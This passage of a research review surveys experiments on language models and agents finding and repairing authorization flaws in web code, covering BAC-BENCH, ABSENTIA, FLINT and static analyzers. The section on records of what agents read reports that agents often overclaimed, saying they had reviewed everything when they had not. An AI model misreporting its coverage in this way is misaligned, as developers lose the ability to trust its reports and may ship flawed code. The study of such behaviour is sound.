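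Tal and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure agreement with Snyk Code, not accuracy. For the next version, they plan to add broken object-level authorization and an independent set of answers.

### Repeating the same review

Each Claude configuration reviewed each application five times with identical instructions. Findings that matched a reference answer usually recurred in every run. Counting each configuration separately, 134 of these 158 findings appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 findings that matched no reference answer, 22 appeared in all five runs and 80 appeared in only one.

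The number of unmatched findings varied widely between configurations. Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort produced five, all of which appeared more than once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort produced 60, of which 37 appeared in only one run. But Sonnet also had higher recall, finding 81% of the reference flaws compared with 68% for Opus.

Developers could run a review several times and keep only the findings that recur. This would remove many one-off reports, but it would not have removed the false alarm about the printing function, which appeared in every run. It would also discard any real flaw that a model reports only occasionally.

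In Semgrep's 2025 experiment, researchers ran the same IDOR instructions three times on each of three applications, and the findings changed every time. In one application, the three runs produced 3, 6 and 11 findings that only partly overlapped. Semgrep believes the agent lost details as it condensed what it had read to fit within the model's limits.

Code size alone could explain the difference in repeatability, so the difference doesn't show that authorization reviews are inherently less repeatable. The largest application in Snyk's benchmark has about 380 lines of code, while the three in Semgrep's repeated runs have between 60,000 and 250,000. In both settings, a single run that reports no flaw is weak evidence that an application is sound.

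### Surface changes and wrong reasons

Early studies also found that models changed their verdicts when researchers renamed variables or reordered code without changing the code's behavior. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) cites several such findings as a sign that models lacked real understanding of the code.

Newer models are still sensitive to such changes, but to very different degrees. When Fei and colleagues rewrote the names and structure of their JavaScript projects without changing the behaviour, F1 fell for all seven models, by 3 to 19 percentage points. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) did not involve security flaws, but tested whether models can work out what programs do when they run. GPT-5.2 scored 99% on the original programs and about 76% on renamed or rewritten ones, while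 another frontier model's score dropped less.

Renaming variables and fields is a questionable test for authorization flaws. A reviewer can trace user input to a database command without meaningful names, but a field called `account_id` may be the only sign in the code that an invoice belongs to somebody. Replacing that name with a meaningless one removes part of the evidence about the authorization policy, so a change in the model's verdict may be reasonable.

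Models can also reach correct verdicts through wrong reasoning. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, from GPT-3.5 to Grok 4, on 114 real flaws and their repairs, and found this in 30.3% of the correct verdicts. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function flawed but identified the wrong line as the cause and described the faulty line as good practice. A developer who followed its explanation would have left the flaw in place.

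The scores above depend on what each test counts as detecting a flaw. Under CORRECT, a model gets credit for a flaw only if it identifies the cause, whereas Cázares's F1 counts any verdict of "flawed" on a flawed snippet. Llama-3.3-70B flagged eight of the ten access-control flaws in his test but named the wrong kind of flaw for two of them.

### What a snippet leaves out

Suppose a test shows the reviewer only the invoice endpoint, while a function in another file compares the accounts before any request reaches the endpoint. The application is sound, but a reviewer who reports a missing check is marked wrong for a reasonable answer. If the snippet also leaves out the policy, the reviewer has to guess whether the accounting application's policy or the small firm's applies.

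Snippets can also be unfair to a reviewer looking for pattern flaws. Some false SQL injection alarms in Cázares's test involved page numbers that earlier code had already converted to integers, which made them harmless. Including that code would solve this problem, but it might not supply an authorization policy.

Authorization flaws also differ in how much code a reviewer needs. Semgrep's *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025) sorted 15 real flaws and 93 false alarms from coding agents by the amount of analysis required. The simplest cases had no authorization at all, and in the next group all the protections were within a small scope. A snippet might contain everything relevant to a case with nearby protections, but when there is no authorization, the researchers must either supply the rest of the application or tell the reviewer that it contains no check.

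Snippet tests can also be too easy. A reviewer that flags any code fetching a record by number, unless it sees a comparison of accounts nearby, would pass the paired test on the invoice endpoint without knowing anything about the policy. It would also pass any other pair whose repair adds such a comparison. It would wrongly flag the small firm's endpoint, but a test built from published flaws would not reveal this error, because an application that shares its records on purpose has no flaw to publish.

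A fairer test would show the reviewer the same endpoint twice, with all the code that runs before it, once with the accounting application's policy and once with the small firm's. The reviewer would pass only if it flagged the endpoint under the first policy and not the second. This would show whether it was applying the policy or guessing one, which none of the experiments above did. It still would not test whether a reviewer can find the endpoint in a large application. On BAC-BENCH, a set of 30 published access-control flaws that Duarte and colleagues assembled, an agent without a systematic search procedure found only three.

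## Experiments on whole applications: flaws missed because the code was not read

In October 2026, Duarte and colleagues reported that an agent found only three of the 30 flaws in BAC-BENCH, while another method using the same language model found 19. The model could evidently recognize most of these flaws, so the difference must come from how each method chose the code to read and prompted the model.

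### How BAC-BENCH credits a detection

BAC-BENCH consists of 30 advisories, which are public notices of security flaws, from 25 open-source web applications. The advisories date from July 2025 to June 2026. Fifteen are labeled CWE-639, ten are labeled CWE-862, and five have other access-control labels. Liu and colleagues have a different benchmark with the same name, which contains 46 flaws and tests whether models can repair them.

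The applications are much larger than those in Snyk's benchmark. The median application has 151,000 lines of server code and 220 endpoints. The largest has more than a million lines, and one application has 999 endpoints.

Each case pairs the flawed version of an application with the version in which its developers fixed the flaw, so BAC-BENCH also allows a paired test. A security researcher compared every case with its advisory and its fix, and corrected the record where the two disagreed. The tool under test gets the source code but no hint about where the flaw is. Its reports then go through two stages:

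1. A program discards every report that neither points to a file involved in the flaw nor names an affected endpoint.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts as a judge. It compares each remaining report with a description of the rule the endpoint should have enforced and of how the code breaks that rule.

The judge is not told which tool wrote a report. It also doesn't see the application's code, so it cannot find the flaw for the tool. To check the judge, one of the paper's authors judged every report it had credited and a sample of those it had rejected, without seeing its decisions, and agreed with it on 81 of 85.

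The benchmark measures recall on one known flaw per case. Reports about anything else in the application count neither for nor against the tool.

### Static analyzers on authorization flaws

CodeQL and Semgrep scan the whole repository, so they cannot miss a flaw by failing to open the file. They still found none of the 30 flaws. Semgrep produced 6,398 reports on the flawed versions, or about 213 per case. Only 66 of these concerned the right file or endpoint, and the judge accepted none of them as identifying the flaw.

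In November 2026 Yang and colleagues got similar results on 69 pairs of flawed and repaired endpoints from 35 repositories. They ran CodeQL on every language in the set except Go, and it flagged none of the flawed versions. Semgrep flagged 17.1% of the flawed versions and 16.2% of the repaired ones, averaged over repositories, and passed 1.0% of the pairs. The two flag rates are almost the same, so Semgrep's rules were mostly matching something that the repairs did not change.

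CodeQL scored zero because it has an IDOR query only for applications written in C#, and neither set of flaws includes any C#. None of the access-control queries that Yang and colleagues could run checks a user's authority over a particular object. A development team could write such a rule for its own application, as Semgrep recommends, but the team would then be supplying the policy, as with the oldest tools for the Linux kernel.

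### From 3 detections to 18

Duarte and colleagues gave the undirected agent a repository, asked it to audit the code from end to end, and let it take up to 200 turns. In each turn the agent could search the code or read part of a file before deciding what to do next. The model was MiniMax-2.5, whose weights anyone can download.

The agent used an average of 59 of its 200 turns, which is too few to examine 220 endpoints and the code behind them one at a time. The turn limit did not cause the poor result, because the agent declared itself finished in 24 of the 30 runs and filled its context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once, in the other six.

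ABSENTIA, the method that Duarte and colleagues propose, does not leave the choice of endpoints to the agent. It works in four steps.

1. One agent identifies the application's framework and libraries. It also works out how the application decides who may see which records, for example by ownership, by role or by both.
2. Two agents independently read the files that declare endpoints and write search patterns for this particular application. An ordinary program then applies the patterns to the source code and builds a map of the endpoints, with the checks and database queries connected to each.
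3. ABSENTIA assigns an agent to each endpoint in the map. The agent reads the endpoint's function and follows the calls it makes into other files.
4. The agent lists the properties that the endpoint should guarantee and looks for the code that enforces each one. It then tries to describe a request that the endpoint would accept even though the property forbids it. If it cannot describe one, it reports nothing.

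For the invoice endpoint, one property would be that only the account that owns an invoice can read it. The agent has to infer this from the application's code.

The researchers also tested a version without the fourth step, in which the agent only names a type of weakness and gives its reasons. All three configurations below use MiniMax-2.5. The last column shows the share of randomly sampled reports that Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed after checking them against the code.

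| Configuration | Known flaws found | Reports per case | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected agent | 3 of 30 | 6 | 73.6% |
| One endpoint at a time (steps 1 to 3) | 18 of 30 | 119 | 40.5% |
| Full method (steps 1 to 4) | 19 of 30 | 77 | 50.8% |

Nearly all the improvement comes from sending the model to each endpoint in turn. The fourth step adds only one detection, which could be chance, but it removes a third of the reports. In the paired test, the full method scores 17 because in two cases it also reported the flaw in the repaired version. All three of the undirected agent's detections still count.

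The undirected agent also has the highest share of confirmed reports. It was usually right when it reported something, but it reported very little. The table implies about 4 confirmed reports per case, compared with about 39 for the full method. It seems more likely that the agent stopped early than that it could not tell flawed code from sound code.

The undirected agent may still have opened the flawed files, among many others, and missed the flaws. The comparison doesn't rule this out, because working through one endpoint at a time changes more than which code gets read. Each agent also has a narrow question, a list of the relevant code and little else in its context window, and the method as a whole uses far more computation. Researchers need a record of what the agent read to tell whether it missed a flaw in code it had opened or never opened that code.

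### Records of what agents read

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, kept such a record for 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. They planted defects in five collections of files and asked agents to review them. Three of the collections contain code, including a payments service with 221 files. One of the defects planted there is an endpoint that accepts a batch of accounts but checks the caller's authority over only the first.

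The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, even though every collection fitted into every model's context window. This measure is lenient, because a file counted as read if the agent had seen just one line of it that appears nowhere else in the collection.

When an agent had seen all the lines needed to establish a defect, it reported the defect 83.2% of the time. When it had not seen them all, it did so 1.8% of the time. The published totals imply that in about four out of five misses, the agent had not read all of the evidence. These figures cover all the planted defects, including those in two collections of documents, and there is no separate figure for authorization.

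Smyth and colleagues also ran an experiment of 1,200 runs with six of the models. In half of the runs, they required the agent to delegate substantial parts of the work to subagents, which it starts and supervises. In the other half, they forbade delegation.

| Average over six models | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |

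This is better evidence than the comparison between read and unread defects, because the researchers, not the agent, chose the condition. But as with ABSENTIA, dividing the work also leaves each agent with less to keep track of. The results for Claude Opus 5 suggest that this smaller load may matter too. With subagents, the share of lines it read rose only from 87.3% to 98.9%, while the share of defects it reported rose from 69.7% to 95.7%.

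The 67.9% figure is not an estimate of a general rate. Smyth and colleagues designed the collections to demand thorough reading, because simpler ones did not reliably lead to incomplete reviews. The agents also had to produce a one-page brief, which may have encouraged them to read selectively.

An agent's own account of how much it has read is unreliable. In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention that the review was incomplete. The undirected agent's statements that it had finished auditing a BAC-BENCH application are therefore weak evidence that it had.

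### The flaws that ABSENTIA missed

ABSENTIA missed 11 of the 30 flaws. In three cases, the search patterns failed to find the flawed endpoint, so it was not in the map and no agent examined it. The three applications use different frameworks, and Duarte and colleagues found no common cause. In the other eight cases, an agent read the endpoint but did not report the flaw.

The researchers then repeated both stages with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.

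| Stage | MiniMax-2.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed endpoint is in the map | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Agent reports the flaw, given the endpoint | 19 of 27 | 22 of 27 |

Sonnet 5 did not find any of the three missing endpoints. It reported three more flaws than MiniMax-2.5, but missed at least one that MiniMax-2.5 had found. Duarte and colleagues point out that repeated runs of a single model can differ by as much. A better model may judge endpoints somewhat more accurately, but this test provides no evidence that it would solve the mapping problem.

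Once a method covers nearly every endpoint, errors of judgement become the main cause of misses. These errors tend to recur. In five runs on each of eight smaller applications, ABSENTIA found four of the flaws every time and missed two every time. Rereading the same endpoint with the same instructions is unlikely to find most of the flaws it missed. Yang and colleagues' agents, when pointed at a single endpoint, passed 74% to 80% of the pairs, though with a different model and different flaws.

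### The price of reading every endpoint

ABSENTIA produces 77 reports per case, which someone has to check. The 50.8% confirmation rate is based on verdicts by Claude Opus 4.8, so the same author who had checked the judge also assessed 100 of the reports without seeing its verdicts. Both the reviewer and Opus read 73 of these reports as claims about authorization. Among those 73, the reviewer confirmed 42% of the full method's reports, while Opus confirmed 50%.

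The reviewer confirmed 43% of the reports from the version without the fourth step, almost the same share as with it. The step clearly reduces the number of reports, but only the model's verdicts suggest that it makes them more accurate.

If 42% of reports are correct, a typical case would yield about 32 correct reports and 45 false alarms. ABSENTIA gives most of its reports its highest confidence rating, so the rating hardly helps a developer decide which to check first. Even the confirmed reports are not established vulnerabilities. Duarte and colleagues call the unpublished findings "candidates", and they had not sent them to the applications' maintainers because they did not want to burden volunteers with unvetted reports.

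The analysis costs about $0.20 per endpoint, or a median of $44 per repository, with a range from $2 to $316. Later runs can be cheaper, because ABSENTIA reuses its verdict on an endpoint if none of the files it depends on have changed. For the median code change in BAC-BENCH, it could reuse 37% of its verdicts. In nine of the 30 cases it could reuse at least 70%, but in eight it could reuse none, because the change affected a file that most endpoints depend on. Reusing verdicts did not noticeably reduce recall.

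FLINT, the detector by Yang and colleagues, also examines every endpoint and flags too many of them. They ran it with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on five whole applications with 786 endpoints, at a cost of less than one cent per endpoint. FLINT reported all five known flaws, but it raised a definite finding against 385 endpoints, or 49%. It ranks its findings, and the researchers read all 24 endpoints in the category where the language model's output also indicated that an attack was possible. Eight were real or plausible flaws, seven had little impact, and nine were not flaws.

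### False alarms when the check is in another file

An agent can also raise a false alarm if the authorization check is in a file it did not open. The table uses figures from Semgrep's IDOR study of November 2025 to show how many of the agents' reports were correct, depending on where the application enforces authorization. All three models are now old.

| Where the check is | Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | Codex, o4-mini | Codex, GPT-5-Codex |
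|---|---|---|---|
| There is none | 11 of 16 | no reports | 0 of 5 |
| In the same function or file | 3 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 25 |
| Spread across several files | 0 of 19 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 10 |
| In framework or other code that runs automatically | 0 of 18 | no reports | 0 of 4 |

The Claude Code column adds up to 14 correct reports, but Semgrep gives the total as 13. The difference is too small to affect the pattern.

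One false alarm concerned an endpoint that returns information about a project. The endpoint's own function contains no check. It calls a second function, which runs an access check defined in the code for project records. That check compares the current user with the project's owner. The agent had looked only at the first function. In another example, an endpoint inherits its login and administrator checks from a more general class, so its own code doesn't call them.

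Claude Code's 37 reports in the last two categories were all wrong, which shows that it often overlooked checks outside the endpoint's file. Semgrep could not measure recall, so the result does not show that the agent misses real flaws in such applications. False reports were also more likely in these categories because the checks existed elsewhere in the code. A report could be right only if the check had a defect or failed to cover some case.

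Reading more code would not have prevented all the false alarms either. In 24 of GPT-5-Codex's 42 incorrect reports, all the relevant protection was in the same function or file as the reported code. Some false alarms concerned data that the application intentionally shows to everybody, such as public profiles. The agent would have needed the application's access policy to avoid those.

### Memory flaws as a comparison

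Incomplete reading would help explain a particular weakness on authorization only if it affected authorization flaws more than others. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the problem is general. The study tested agents on 110 known memory errors in C and C++ projects, all of them pattern flaws: failing to release memory, using memory after releasing it, and using a pointer that may be null.

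Codex with GPT-5.4 found 66 of the 110 flaws, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 found 65. The researchers attributed 40 of Codex's 44 misses and 40 of Claude Code's 45 to two causes, which they counted together. Either the agent did not identify the role of a relevant function, for example that it allocates memory, or it identified that role but did not examine the place where the code used the function incorrectly.

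Only the second cause is purely a failure to read, but the first can lead to it because the agents begin by searching for function names that suggest memory handling. In one file of more than 17,000 lines, both agents searched for such functions, but neither identified the project's own allocation function, `nlmsg_new`, so neither found the path on which the program leaks the memory.

Li, Jiang and colleagues tested this explanation on the 50 memory leaks by giving the tools a list of each project's allocation and release functions.

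| Tool | Leaks found without the list | Leaks found with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 34 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 40 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| CodeQL | 3 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

With the list, the agents knew both what to search for and what the functions do, so the gain reflects both better search and better knowledge. Similarly, an agent that does not know the names of an application's own authorization functions may fail to find a check or to notice where one is missing.

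Codex, running GPT-5.4, found 99 of 155 known Java flaws, which included injection, path traversal and unreleased resources. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, found 127. The flaws they missed again tended to be in longer files. Both agents found a much larger share than the 3 of 30 that MiniMax-2.5 found, but this does not show that authorization flaws are harder to find, because the models, projects and agent software all differed. A fair comparison would test one undirected agent on applications that contain both kinds of flaw.

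### Injection flaws with the same method

Duarte and colleagues ran ABSENTIA unchanged on the injection categories of the OWASP Benchmark, a set of artificial web applications in Python and Java. Every case is labelled as flawed or sound, so false alarms can be counted exactly. The table shows averages over the categories, which include SQL injection, path traversal and similar flaws.

| Test | Flawed cases reported | Sound cases reported |
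|---|---|---|
| Python, MiniMax-2.5 | 85% | 42% |
| Python, Claude Sonnet 5 | 95% | 14% |
| Java, MiniMax-2.5 | 100% | 62% |

One way to compare tools is to subtract the second percentage from the first. On Python, ABSENTIA with MiniMax-2.5 had the best result, 43 points, followed by IRIS, which combines a language model with CodeQL, at 24. On Java, CodeQL did better than ABSENTIA, with 49 points to 37.

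Examining every endpoint is therefore a way to search for flaws in general, not only authorization flaws. The experiment cannot show how many injection flaws an undirected agent would have missed by not reading the code, because Duarte and colleagues ran that agent only on the authorization cases. ABSENTIA's result of 85% or 100% on injection, against 19 of 30 on authorization, does not mean that it is better at injection, because the injection cases are artificial and the authorization flaws come from real applications.

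Static analyzers might catch an injection flaw that an agent never reads, because they go through all the code and have rules for injection. They are still far from a complete safeguard, as CodeQL found only 22 of the 155 Java flaws in the study by Li, Jiang and colleagues. For authorization flaws, they may not help at all. CodeQL and Semgrep found none of the 30 in BAC-BENCH, so running them after an undirected agent would have added nothing to the three flaws it found.

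An agent reviewing a pull request has less trouble finding the right file, because the edits point to it. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) sorts agents' misses by cause, one of which is never opening a file involved in the flaw. The way the tasks were built made such misses rare, since the edits exposed those files in nearly every task.

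## Experiments on single endpoints: checks that look right but protect nothing

Once a reviewer has the right endpoint, it still has to decide whether the code protects the object. The invoice endpoint is a simple case because it has no ownership check. Other endpoints have a check that looks correct but restricts nobody. In November 2026, Yang and colleagues tested how well models judge both kinds of endpoint, telling them in advance which one to examine.

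### A permission check that approves everyone

One of the flaws they found is in a popular open-source business-intelligence platform, which they do not name. Its users can create access tokens, which let scripts and other programs use the platform on their behalf. One endpoint deletes tokens, and users should be able to delete only their own.

Before the deletion, the code calls a permission library to check whether the caller may delete the token, and it ends the request if not. The call uses the right library, action and object type. But the code passes the library a description that names the caller as the token's owner, rather than the stored token itself. Every token therefore appears to belong to the caller, and the check approves everyone.

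The researchers showed DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash this endpoint and the functions it calls, and asked it to find authorization flaws. The model reported none. When they asked whether anything restricted the deletion, it cited the permission check.

The same model did find the flaw when the researchers ran it inside each of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which could read the whole repository. The repository contains a clue to the policy, since the endpoints that list and replace tokens fetch only the caller's own tokens.

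### Flawed and repaired versions of 69 endpoints

The main experiment was a paired test on the 69 endpoints that the researchers also used to test CodeQL and Semgrep. Each pair contains an endpoint's code before and after developers repaired a published access-control flaw. The code is in Go, Java, Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Every reviewer in the table used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so the differences come from what the model could read and how its answers were processed.

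In the single reading, the model received one question and one slice of code, which contained the endpoint's function, the checks attached to it, and the functions it calls, two levels deep. The agents could read anything in the repository. FLINT started from the same slice as the single reading, and a conventional program verified the model's claims.

| Reviewer | Flawed versions flagged | Repaired versions flagged | Pairs passed |
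|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading | 46.7% | 11.1% | 36.7% |
| Claude Code | 91.9% | 12.3% | 79.6% |
| Codex | 97.1% | 22.9% | 74.3% |
| FLINT | 85.2% | 27.2% | 62.8% |

These are averages over repositories, because one repository supplied 15 of the 69 pairs.

The model missed more than half of the flaws when it had only the slice, but very few when it worked as an agent. Claude Code raised barely more false alarms than the single reading. Fei and colleagues had found that giving a model more JavaScript code only added false alarms, but they chose the code, whereas these agents could look up whatever they needed. Access to more files may not explain the whole gain, because the agents also had many more steps and ran at their default settings, while the single reading used a low reasoning setting.

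The results suggest that models can judge authorization. An inexpensive model passed at least three quarters of the pairs, while guessing would pass a quarter. However, the model was given the endpoint to examine and the kind of flaw to look for.

In a second run, FLINT again flagged 61 of the flawed versions, but it flagged 34 of the repaired ones instead of 21. The paper reports no repeated runs for the agents, so the five-point gap between Claude Code and Codex may just be variation between runs.

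### Altering a correct repair

An agent could pass many of these pairs just by noticing whether a check is present. To test whether the reviewers verified the check itself, Yang and colleagues altered 33 of the repairs so that the original attack worked again. Each check was still there but had one of three defects. The table covers the 31 altered repairs for which every reviewer gave an answer.

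| Defect in the check | Single reading | Claude Code | Codex | FLINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It requires too weak a permission (19) | 4 | 15 | 18 | 13 |
| A failure does not end the request (8) | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| It tests someone other than the caller (4) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| All (31) | 14 | 27 | 30 | 24 |

The single reading caught nearly every case in which the code ignored a failed check, because the fault is visible in the code itself. It caught only 4 of the 19 weak permissions. To recognize one, a reviewer has to know which permission the application's policy requires for the action. The agents did much better on these, probably because other parts of the repository show which permissions similar actions require.

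The reviewers also examined the correct repairs. Claude Code flagged the altered version and not the correct one in 24 cases, Codex in 23, FLINT in 18 and the single reading in 10. The agents therefore did more than accept or reject every check. The sample is small, however, and the differences between FLINT and the agents in how many altered repairs they flagged could be due to chance.

Real misleading checks may be harder than these artificial ones. The researchers knew exactly which access was unprotected in 75 confirmed flaws. In 32 of them, the endpoint had a check that left that access open, and in the other 43 it required only a login.

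| Reviewer | Found despite a misleading check | Found where there was only a login |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 12 of 32 (38%) | 22 of 43 (51%) |
| Codex | 15 of 32 (47%) | 25 of 43 (58%) |
| FLINT | 18 of 32 (56%) | 27 of 43 (63%) |

All three did somewhat worse when there was a misleading check. The gaps were 7 to 14 percentage points, too small to be conclusive with so few flaws. All three also missed many flaws in endpoints that had only a login, so misleading checks cannot be the whole problem.

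### The right endpoint for the wrong reason

These last figures are lower than those in the paired test partly because the scoring was stricter. In the paired test, any report inside the endpoint counted as a detection. Here a reviewer also had to identify the unprotected access. Yang and colleagues applied both standards to 41 flaws they had discovered and reproduced themselves.

| Reviewer | Endpoints flagged | Flagged for the right reason |
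|---|---|---|
| Codex | 40 of 41 | 23 |
| Claude Code | 34 of 41 | 21 |
| FLINT | 33 of 41 | 28 |

FLINT flagged the fewest endpoints of the three but was right about the reason most often.

The scoring may be unfair to the agents. An agent got credit only if it named a location within five lines of the unprotected access, so it could get no credit for a correct description of the flaw if it pointed to another part of the endpoint. FLINT also had an advantage on all of these tests, because the researchers built the datasets and kept developing FLINT while running it on them. Its results on new code could be worse. The researchers say they turned each missed flow or crash into a general rule. One such rule rejects checks like the one in the token endpoint. Without that rule, FLINT loses exactly one detection among the 41 flaws and the 69 pairs, the one in the token endpoint.

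Models also often give wrong reasons for their verdicts on other kinds of flaw. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 64 pairs of C functions, in which the flawed version uses memory after releasing it. GPT-5.6-sol gave the correct verdict 59% of the time but named the right type of flaw in only 13% of the flawed functions. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, fewer than 30% of responses contained correct reasoning about both versions of a pair.

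### Reporting a flaw and clearing code

A reviewer can prove that the invoice endpoint is flawed with one example of a customer requesting and receiving another customer's invoice. To clear the endpoint, the reviewer has to rule out every such request, which means accounting for every access on every path through the code. If the reviewer reports a flaw that isn't there, a developer can read the cited lines and dismiss the report, but if the reviewer wrongly clears the endpoint, nobody has a reason to check it again.

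FLINT treats the two kinds of statement differently. A model may propose a flaw, but only a check that a program has verified can clear an access. It works in four steps:

1. The model lists the stored objects that a request can select and every place where the endpoint reads or changes one. FLINT accepts this list as it is, because a mistaken entry can only lead to an extra report.
2. The model lists the checks that protect those objects and quotes the line for each. FLINT treats these as unproven.
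3. A conventional program traces where each value in a check comes from: the logged-in user, the request, a stored record or a constant. It then follows the paths through the code to see whether a sufficient check comes before each access takes effect.
4. If an access remains uncleared, the program states an objection. The model can concede the flaw, ask for more code or point to another check, which has to pass the same verification.

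For the token endpoint, the model at first listed no check. After the objection, it cited the permission library as its defence of the deletion. The program traced the description passed to the library and found values from the caller and the request but none from the stored token, so it rejected the defence, and FLINT reported the flaw.

Verification accounts for most of FLINT's advantage over the single reading. FLINT passed 62.8% of the pairs with verification, but only 38.8%, about the same as the single reading, when Yang and colleagues accepted the model's list of checks largely unverified. The position of a check also matters. FLINT flagged 61 of the flawed versions, but would flag only 49 if it counted any valid check regardless of position, because in the other 12 the check comes too late or is on a different path.

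However, FLINT also keeps reporting an endpoint when its check is sound but too unusual for the program to verify. This explains much of its 27.2% false-alarm rate on repaired code. Developers can reduce false alarms by reading only the most confident category of reports, in which the model's own output acknowledges the flaw and describes an attack. That category covers 47.9% of the flawed versions and 4.5% of the repaired ones, matching the recall of the single reading with less than half the false alarms.

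FLINT's results also depend on the model it uses. With the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it passed only 29.6% of the pairs. The larger model listed no accesses for 22 of 141 endpoint versions, compared with 6 for the smaller one. The researchers wrote the instructions while working with the smaller model.

### What a clearance guarantees

Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about FLINT's clearances. If FLINT clears an access, then every path to it passes a check that involves the caller, concerns the right object, is strong enough, and either ends the request on failure or filters the query. The proof rests on five assumptions:

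- When the program follows a function call, it has found the function that the application really runs.
- The value that the model identifies as the logged-in user is that user. The program confirms only that it does not come from the request.
- A permission function that passes the program's tests really decides whether the user may access the object. It also grants the authority it declares, unless its name suggests less.
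- A query filter, or a link from an object to its parent, grants as much authority as the model says, unless the code contradicts this.
- Checks attached to an endpoint's declaration run before the endpoint does.

The assumptions about permission functions, filters and links involve the application's policy, which the code may not reveal. For example, permission to view a workspace may or may not entitle a user to read the passwords stored in it. FLINT can verify that the code checks for that permission, but not that it is the right one to require. It partly makes up for this by asking the model whether the action requires a more specific permission.

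The theorem also covers only the accesses that the model listed in the first step. If the model leaves out a deletion, FLINT never examines it. In five whole applications, FLINT cleared 335 endpoints, and a separate test found 10 that might contain an access missing from the model's list.

To test the verification itself, the researchers gave it 2,926 claims that cited real code and were intended to falsely present it as protection. Four cleared an access, all on the same endpoint, where FLINT had reported the wrong access and the claims happened to be true.

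A reviewer that only approves a pull request offers none of this. Its approval may be based on a check it verified, a check it only noticed, or no check at all, and the developer usually cannot tell which.

### What was wrong in 112 endpoints

FLINT's search of 57 popular applications led to 112 confirmed new flaws in 44 of them. Yang and colleagues sorted the flaws by cause.

| Cause | Flaws |
|---|---|
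| The check concerns a different object | 41 |
| No check protects the object | 40 |
| The request supplies the identity that the check tests | 12 |
| The code does not enforce the check | 9 |
| The check demands too little authority | 5 |
| The check covers only some of the requested objects | 4 |
| The request can set a record's owner | 1 |

Most of these endpoints check something, such as the caller's role or access to a parent object. A reviewer who asked only whether an authorization check was present could approve most of them. The token endpoint, for example, looks almost correct.

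The breakdown describes the flaws FLINT can find, which may differ from authorization flaws in general. FLINT traces which object a check concerns, so it is well suited to finding checks on the wrong object. It is less good at finding flaws in which a request sets a record's owner, because the model sometimes fails to list that kind of access.

### From one endpoint to a whole application

Claude Code did well in the paired test, but the same accuracy could produce mostly false alarms in a real application, where most endpoints have no flaw. Suppose an application has 220 endpoints, the median in the benchmark by Duarte and colleagues, and 5 of them are flawed. At its paired-test accuracy, Claude Code would flag 91.9% of the 5 flawed endpoints, or about 5, and 12.3% of the 215 sound ones, or about 26, so only about one report in seven would be right. The table repeats the calculation for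 the other reviewers.

| Reviewer | True reports | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading | 2.3 | 24 | 9% |
| Claude Code | 4.6 | 26 | 15% |
| Codex | 4.9 | 49 | 9% |
| FLINT, all definite reports | 4.3 | 58 | 7% |
| FLINT, most confident category | 2.4 | 10 | 20% |

The assumed figure of 5 flaws has a large effect on the result. If 30 of the 220 endpoints were flawed, Claude Code would produce about 28 true reports and 23 false ones. Thirty flawed endpoints are possible, since the human reviewer's verdicts on ABSENTIA imply about 32 correct reports per application, although several reports could concern the same endpoint.

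The false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it was measured on code that developers had just repaired. Repairs often add an explicit check in or near the endpoint. An ordinary endpoint may instead be protected by code in a distant file, or may be deliberately open to everyone, and either could cause more false alarms. But many endpoints handle no private objects, so a reviewer has little to object to.

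Yang and colleagues have some evidence on this from the 227 neighbours of their known flaws. The single reading flagged 11.1% of the repaired endpoints but 26% of these neighbours, and FLINT flagged 27.2% and 52%. Some of the flagged neighbours had real flaws, so the increase is not all false alarms, and endpoints next to a known flaw may not be typical. The researchers did not run the agents on the neighbours or on whole applications. If Claude Code's false-alarm rate rose to 26%, it would produce 56 false reports on the 215 sound endpoints.

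Such a review would be affordable. Claude Code took a median of 167 seconds per endpoint, or about 10 hours for 220 endpoints in sequence, at a total cost of roughly 42 yuan. The developers' time to read the reports would probably cost more.

### Repairing authorization flaws

A model needs more detail about the policy to repair a flaw than to report one, because the new check must refuse the attacker and still admit everyone who should have access. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested this on 46 published flaws from six web applications, including a medical-records system and a note-taking service.

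Each flaw had two tests, which ran on a working copy of the application. The first repeats the published attack. If the flaw exposes data, the test places a unique marker in the victim's record and looks for it in the response the attacker receives. If the flaw allows changes, the test checks the database. The second test confirms that legitimate users can still do what they could before. A repair succeeds only if it passes both tests.

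The models received a description of the flaw and how to trigger it, so they did not have to discover it. Eight models first answered in a single turn, seeing only the files that the official repair had changed. The researchers then let them correct patches that failed to apply, and finally let them request other files from the repository. They also tested two agents, which had the whole repository from the start. Each system tried each repair three times.

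| Set-up | Successful repairs |
|---|---|
| Eight models, one answer | 37.7% |
| Eight models, with error messages for unusable patches | 51.2% |
| Eight models, with error messages and other files | 66.0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 76.8% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.0% |

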